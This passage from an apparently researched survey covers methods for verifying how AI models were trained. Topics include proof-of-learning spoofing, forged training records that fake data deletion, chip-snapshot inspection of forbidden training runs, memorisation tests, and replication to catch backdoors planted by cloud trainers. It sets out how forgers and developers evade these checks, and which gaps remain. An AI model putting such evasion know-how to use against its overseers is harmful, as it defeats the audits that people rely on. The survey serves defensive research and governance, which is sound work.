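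A relative tolerance also doesn't help with steps that the verifier never re-runs. As Jia and colleagues had foreseen in 2021, a forger who knows Q can make the Q largest updates genuine, so the steps the verifier checks don't represent the rest. When Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5, the verifier chose the five genuine updates every time and missed all the false ones. It detected the forgery only when Q was larger than the forger had planned for.

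A safe subset would have to include at least one invalid update whenever the record contains any. To choose such a subset, the verifier would need to know which updates the final model depends on, or which could not exist if earlier ones were wrong. An update's size is weak evidence of either, and researchers who study training algorithms have not solved the problem.

### Is there a cheap genuine route to stolen weights?

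The spoofs so far contain steps that honest training would not produce. If a forger could reach the same weights through real training steps, using less computation than the original training, even a perfect check of every step would accept the record. Whether this is possible is an open problem in learning theory. Training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, each reachable by many paths, and nobody has proved whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find a path to them.

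Fang and colleagues looked for such a route and found none. They tried to steer a model towards a stolen one by taking a single training step on each image in the dataset in turn. No step brought the model closer, whether it was new or had already trained for 200 epochs. They infer that reordering the data will not work either. This is good evidence but not proof, because averaging the updates from a batch can cancel out the parts that point in unrelated directions, so the average may bring the model closer even when no single image does.

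Altering the data didn't work either, because bringing the weights closer to the target tended to make the model worse at its task. Even when the forger could also use a custom update rule, the model was still far from the target after as much computation as honest training takes.

A forger could also train honestly and hope for a run that needs unusually little computation. If the computation needed for training has mean E and variance V, the probability that a run needs at most a fraction c of the mean is no more than V/((1 − c)²E²). With a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the chance of a run needing half the mean or less is at most 4%. The forger would need at least 27 runs for a two-in-three chance of getting one, which would take far more computation than it would save.

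No attempted fix has stopped people from forging training records with less computation than training takes, though nobody has proved that a fix is impossible. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning robust, and suggest relying more on cryptographic commitments, which make provers fix their data before the check. Exact replay, as in OPEN-1B, removes the tolerance for small mismatches but doesn't settle whether forging can take less computation than training.

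### Judging a record by the data it implies

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) classify possible forgeries and then design a defence. A forger can fabricate the data, or can manipulate the training algorithm so that it moves the model towards the stolen weights whatever the data. In 2021, Jia and colleagues had dismissed the threat from a penalty that pulls a model towards stolen weights, because the penalty would appear in the recorded settings. Chang and colleagues object that a verifier may not be able to inspect a training algorithm that the prover hands over as a finished program.

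Their defence relies on honest checkpoints depending more on the training data than forged ones do. They measure this dependence with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and prove that it is higher in honest records than in those made with a manipulated algorithm. The proof assumes that any algorithm that reaches the stolen weights with less computation must tend towards them regardless of the data. It also assumes that finding data to produce a given update takes more computation than computing an update. Together, these assumptions exclude the genuine, less computationally demanding route to the weights that Fang and colleagues could not rule out, so the theorem does not settle whether one exists.

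In the proposed scheme, the prover submits everything except the training data. The verifier constructs a small set of synthetic images such that a model trained on them follows the recorded checkpoints. If the record is genuine, those images should resemble the real data. To test this, the verifier trains three new models on the synthetic images and measures their accuracy on real test images. The claimant whose record leads to the highest accuracy wins.

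Chang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three networks, each time comparing one honest record with seven false ones. With the largest synthetic sets (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest record scored higher than every false one in all six settings. The margin was sometimes thin. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the honest record's accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best false one. With 100 synthetic images and the smallest network on CIFAR-10, the best false record scored nearly twice as high as the honest one, so a court would have to know in advance how many images are enough.

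The scheme also relies on comparing rival claims, so it is unclear how it would reach a verdict when there is only one, as when a regulator checks a single developer. Applying it to large language models would be harder still, because most methods for constructing the synthetic data are designed for images and the computation grows with the model. Chang and colleagues add that a mistaken verdict could have serious legal consequences, and that real use may require a formal proof that the implementation is secure.

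### Can a developer prove that data is gone?

In an ownership dispute, the thief has only the final weights, but a developer who wants to fake a deletion also has the complete training record and can edit it. Anvith Thudi, Jia, Ilia Shumailov and Papernot examine the developer's case in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). They state that they are not attacking proof-of-learning, which was designed to defend against a different adversary.

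Thudi and colleagues begin with approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the existing weights to bring them close to what retraining without the deleted data would have given. SISA, by contrast, retrains part of the system without that data. Many researchers judged approximate unlearning by how close the weights came to the retrained ones. Thudi and colleagues object that different datasets can produce the same weights. A training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and two batches with no examples in common can have nearly the same average.

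They call the substitution of one batch for another forging. Write w_i for the weights at step i, x_i for the batch and g for the training rule. A forged record keeps every checkpoint but replaces x_i with another batch x̃_i, such that the distance between w_{i+1} and g(w_i, x̃_i) is at most the tolerance ε. If the developer can do this for every step that used the deleted data, two things follow:

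- The existing weights are weights that training without the data could have produced. By the closeness standard, the developer has unlearned the data by doing nothing.
- The edited record shows a plausible run without the data and passes verification, although no such run took place.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a training record can prove that a data point was not used in training. A developer can only make an auditable claim to have used a particular algorithm, and outsiders must be able to inspect that algorithm.

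Their mathematical argument is about large batches. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights. The average update over a batch of b independent examples has variance σ²/b, so the probability that it is ε or more from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). If two batches' updates are both within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other. As b grows, nearly all batches produce nearly the same update, so one can be substituted for another.

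This shows that forging is possible for any tolerance above zero, but not that it is practical for a given model. Because the bound depends on bε², a tolerance ten times tighter requires batches a hundred times larger for the same guarantee. In the strongest version of the theorem, the developer can also choose the batch size and collect new data indefinitely.

In a small experiment, Thudi and colleagues sampled training steps from a LeNet5 digit classifier and searched for replacement batches that left out one particular image. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about 10⁻⁶, before any hardware noise. Smaller batches gave much larger errors. When the replacements came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022.

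Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) applied forging to membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a model trained on a particular data point. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, they show how a developer correctly accused of training on a point could respond with a forged record that leaves it out. They produced such records for at least 98.8% of the points in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method fails for outliers because no combination of ordinary examples has the same effect on the weights, and they prove a version of this for linear models. Forging is therefore easiest for typical data, whose removal would probably change the model least.

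### How small an error is small enough?

A verifier will compare a forging error, even one as small as 10⁻⁶, with the error of an honest re-run. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), using tables, images and text and several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind language models). Forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than honest ones. A verifier who sets the tolerance by measuring real hardware noise would easily detect forgeries made with the existing methods, including those of Thudi and colleagues and of Kong and colleagues.

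Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier should accept no error at all, because computer arithmetic is deterministic, and they prove that the existing forging methods cannot achieve zero error. Thudi and colleagues had assumed that a tolerance of zero was impossible. Suliman and colleagues, who discuss Baluta and colleagues' work, consider zero tolerance feasible if the verifier has the original hardware and software, but unrealistic as a general rule. The exact replay of OPEN-1B has since weakened that objection.

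For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues turn the problem of forging a training step exactly into a system of linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions, but most are not usable data, because an image needs pixel values between 0 and 255 and each example needs a proper label. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, a very simple model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) instead derives bounds, for smooth models, on the volume of data that could replace a deleted point within a given tolerance.

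These replies largely answer the practical threat from the published forging methods, provided that the verifier chooses the tolerance carefully. They do not make it possible to verify a deletion from the weights alone, since someone who has only the final model has no steps to re-run. If two people upload the same photograph and one asks for its deletion, the developer can also say that the model trained on the other person's copy, and even an exact replay cannot show otherwise. Thudi and colleagues use a similar example, in which friends lend identical Lego bricks for a castle, to ask what deletion should mean.

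Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer proves cryptographically that a calculation used particular data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this approach to unlearning and includes defences against two published forging methods. But Thudi and colleagues warn that proving the calculation is not enough. A developer could use the old record to find replacement batches, then run a verifiable calculation on them. An auditor would also need to know where the data came from and what information the developer used to choose it. Most users would lack the resources to check such proofs, so Thudi and colleagues expect that a trusted regulator might have to do it for them.

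Jia has since returned to the subject in *The Erasure Illusion* (December 2025), which is about tests of forgetting in language models.

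## 2021–2026: Checking claims about training for regulators and treaties

Thudi and colleagues expected that a trusted regulator might have to check developers' proofs on behalf of users. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe such a regulator's role in *SoK: Machine Learning Governance*. They define governance as balancing the benefits of machine learning against its risks to privacy, fairness and the correctness of a system's outputs. (Security researchers call a survey that organises a field an SoK, or "systematisation of knowledge".) Jia was one of five student authors who contributed equally, and Papernot was the senior author.

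They list six parties: the end user, the model's owner, the builder who trains it, the data collector, adversaries, and a trusted arbitrator, whom they also call the regulator. These parties want different things, so the survey treats governance as a game. In one example, a regulator caps privacy loss and allows a gap of at most 10% in how often the model favours different groups of people. A company hires two builders, who compete to make the most accurate model within those limits. The regulator then tests the winning model and sets a fine or a reward.

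They put ownership first, because nobody can hold a company responsible for a model without showing that the model belongs to it. They present proof-of-learning as one way to show this. They also use it as an example of the logs that make developers accountable, and as a source of assurance, meaning evidence that a system meets its requirements, in this case that the stated training produced the weights.

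The survey also distinguishes audits with access to code and logs from audits that can only query the model. An auditor with that access can check a SISA deletion by reading the code. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess from the model's answers whether it trained on a data point, and such tests often give false positives.

The regulator in this survey enforces privacy and fairness rules on companies. Other people proposed using training records to enforce limits on computation or to check that countries are keeping to a treaty. Their proposals belong to compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and computation used to build it. Jia's contribution to that field is the protocol that others adapted.

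### Catching a forbidden training run

The adaptation began with Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a large language model. Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs at home and verify each other's compliance abroad. A rule might limit the total computation, forbid certain training data or require approval for models that score above a threshold on a test. The precedent is nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and inspectors have to find out which. Shavit's system works as follows:

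1. **Chips take snapshots.** At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash that the developer cannot change. Random timing prevents the developer from loading innocent weights just before a snapshot.
2. **The developer keeps records.** For every run, the developer saves a training transcript with the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints.
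3. **Inspectors sample chips.** They pick chips at random, check the serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the hashes.
4. **The developer explains each snapshot.** The developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. The verifier re-runs parts of that training, as in proof-of-learning, and then checks whether the run followed the rules.
5. **Governments track chips.** A register follows each chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

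Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations at the speed of an Nvidia H100. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it took at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence. Since 0.997^771 is about 0.1, inspectors who check 771 chips over the year have a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit's figures for several sizes of run are:

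| Operations in the run | Chips needed for one year | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Allowing for faster chips, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

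### A prover who already has the real record

Proof-of-learning was designed to stop a thief who lacks the original training record and wants to save computation. A developer hiding a forbidden run has the true record, controls every machine involved, and may be a government willing to spend twice the cost of training to avoid detection. Shavit therefore defines a harder problem, proof-of-training-transcript. The verifier must accept the original transcript and reject any that differs substantially in its data or settings, even if producing the false one took more computation than the training did.

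Shavit suggests ways to make cheating harder, though they do not solve this problem. Verifiers could require the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public method, which would stop anyone from reporting one long run as several short ones. The developer could also commit to the data and settings before training, and the chip would log a hash of that commitment. Nobody knows before training what the snapshots will contain, so nobody can prepare a false transcript to match them. Committing to the data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data as it goes. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

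Developers would not want a foreign inspector to see their data and weights, so Shavit proposes running the checks on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of the files, then loads the files into the cluster, where the verifier's programs run and report whether the checks passed. Two rival governments would have to agree on hardware that neither could have tampered with, which might be as hard as agreeing on the treaty.

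Undeclared chips are a more basic weakness. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Tracking new chips is more realistic, since fewer than two dozen factories could make the required kind. But data-centre chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these from AI training. Until someone finds a way, owners must be able to exempt some chips, and the system can only show that no forbidden run took place on the rest.

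The scheme also assumes that the most dangerous models need the most computation. Shavit acknowledges that people could do serious harm with small models or by fine-tuning existing large ones. Better algorithms also make enforcement harder. If a developer can reach the same capability with a thirteenth of the computation, inspectors covering 100,000 chips need 771 inspections a year instead of 60 (last two rows of the table). A rule based on test scores would not need computation as a stand-in for capability, because the verifier could test the model using the weights in the transcript, but inspectors would still have to find the training run first.

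### Checking which data a model trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addressed a narrower version of the problem. Dami Choi and David Duvenaud, like Jia, were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and they and Shavit thanked Papernot and Thudi for discussions. In a proof-of-training-data, the developer gives the verifier a dataset, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier should accept the true dataset with high probability and reject any other that a developer could feasibly substitute. A protocol that achieved this would also solve proof-of-learning, because the verifier could calculate from the data how much computation the training took.

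Their main test relies on their finding that a language model predicts a passage unusually well right after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure memorisation as the model's average error on text it has never seen minus its error on the passage. If the developer reports the data order truthfully, memorisation of each stretch of data should rise most at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. Predicting text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and a 1% sample is enough, so the verifier can test every stretch instead of re-running training on a few.

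The same measure can show whether the developer skipped some of the data. Choi and colleagues measure how much memorisation rises for unseen text and set a cut-off that the lowest tenth of passages fall below. If the developer trained on a stretch of data, few of its passages should fall below that cut-off. If the developer skipped half of the stretch, a tenth of the skipped half will fall below it, as with unseen text, which makes at least 5% of the whole stretch. Dividing the share of passages below the cut-off by 10% therefore gives an upper limit on the fraction the developer skipped.

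A second safeguard fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes the whole dataset, combines the result with a random number and uses this as the seed for both. Changing one character of the data changes the entire order. A forger cannot design a batch for a particular set of weights, because they have to choose the data before knowing which weights it will be used to update. In principle, this blocks the altered images of Zhang and colleagues and the replacement batches of Thudi and colleagues. Choi and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this but did not run those attacks.

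They did simulate other kinds of cheating, mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text):

- **Splicing two runs.** The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the earlier data. Filling the gap with invented checkpoints hides the jump, but those checkpoints fail the memorisation test.
- **Skipping data.** The test consistently told honest stretches apart from ones where the developer had skipped data, even when only 5% was missing. A high upper limit does not prove that the developer skipped anything, so the verifier has to re-run the suspicious stretch to confirm it.
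- **Adding secret data.** The memorisation test misses this because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for. Adding 50% more of the same kind of text to one stretch, or 5% of computer code, moved the weights noticeably further than usual. Smaller additions to a few stretches escape detection.

The main gap is in detecting secretly added data, a small amount of which can plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot detect backdoors or copyright violations, and that a developer might hide large changes by secretly lowering the learning rate. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and re-running suspicious stretches adds more. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the verifier needs access to the data, weights and code.

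### Removing noise and keeping secrets

Many spoofs exploit the verifier's tolerance for hardware noise. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove the noise by controlling how the trainer's and auditor's machines round. Both machines calculate with more digits than they need and round each intermediate result. Rounding alone fails when their results fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. If one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a result is close enough to a halfway point for the machines to disagree, and the auditor copies that choice.

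The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor repeats the whole run, and both sides keep hashes of their checkpoints. If the final results differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs differ, which takes about 11 comparisons for 2,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to re-run only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

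Srivastava and colleagues report that their log for GPT-2 takes less than 1/140 as much storage as proof-of-learning, about 20 megabytes per training step instead of 2.78 gigabytes. But the larger figure is for a prover that saves a checkpoint at every step. If the prover saves one every 100 steps, proof-of-learning needs about 28 megabytes per step, nearly the same as the log. For ResNet-50, the log takes over 90 megabytes per step, about as much as the weights themselves. The auditor used at most about 25 of the logged choices per step on average, so the log could be made smaller. OPEN-1B, which came later, needs no log because its software fixes the order of every sum.

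An auditor who replays the training still sees the data and the model. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this but require much more computation. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first such proof for training deep neural networks. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took 6 seconds to train and audit that step.

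Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps on one chip would take between two and four weeks. These figures are for a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, so proving the full training of such a model would take far longer. Much of the time and memory is needed because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, these values and the work on them take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the program has to handle the layers one at a time to fit on one chip.

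In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof hides the training examples, the gradients and the optimiser's state. The verifier learns only a few fingerprints, the declared budgets and whether the run followed the agreed policy. For sensitive material such as export-controlled data, the trainer can disclose rough totals without identifying individual examples. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it.

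Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that needs less computation and shows that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. For a 13-billion-weight model, this proof takes about 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. It could suit a rule about what a model can do, though it reveals nothing about the training data. A developer can also give a valid proof for one training run while carrying out a forbidden run elsewhere, so treaty inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared chips.

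### Re-running on rival servers or the trainer's own machines

In 2025, Jia and colleagues returned to re-running short stretches of training, this time for customers who hire cloud companies to train their models. A dishonest company might plant a backdoor, and the customer may lack the computing power to check. In their method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), one server does all the training, and the customer also sends a few randomly chosen stretches to other companies' servers. The customer then measures the Zest distance between every pair of returned models. Honest servers did the same work, so their models should be close together, while the model from a server that also trained a backdoor should be farther from the others.

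They tested this in 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones, an overall accuracy of 99.6%. Attackers who knew the method and tried to imitate honest models failed to get close enough to pass as honest. In their main example, training consists of 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating one stretch on 15 extra servers adds a third to the training work, and repeating it on two adds about 4%. If a company tampers with only one step, checking one stretch has about a 2% chance of catching it, though later training may erase such a brief change.

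RTTD doesn't need a trusted auditor, but it assumes that the servers don't collude and that enough of them are honest. The standard version needs about six honest servers to work reliably, and Zest limits it to models that sort inputs into categories. A customer can use servers from competing cloud companies, but a treaty inspector checking a government's secret training run would have no independent servers to compare, because the government would not send its data to outside servers.

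In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer's own machines re-run some steps during training. After each step, a recording program takes hashes of the data, the optimiser's state and a compressed sketch of the weights. It then derives a random number from those hashes to decide whether to replay the step. The trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the program will check it. Each sketch must match the next step's starting point, so the trainer cannot swap in different weights between steps. The verifier receives a signed chain of these records and doesn't have to repeat any training.

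The largest model Liu and Sharma tested has 2.02 billion weights. On two H100 chips, with 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a single false step has a 1% chance of being replayed, but if there are 300 false steps, the program has a 95% chance of replaying at least one. They report that the system reliably caught secret additions of data that were large enough to poison a model and that the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues missed.

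They built it mainly so that researchers could trust each other's published results. The extra training time might be a problem for a government, since Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. The fast version also depends on a small, deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program, which may be reasonable for a university laboratory. Shavit, who had governments in mind, assumed that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat even a chip's built-in security, so he wanted inspectors to examine the hardware in person.
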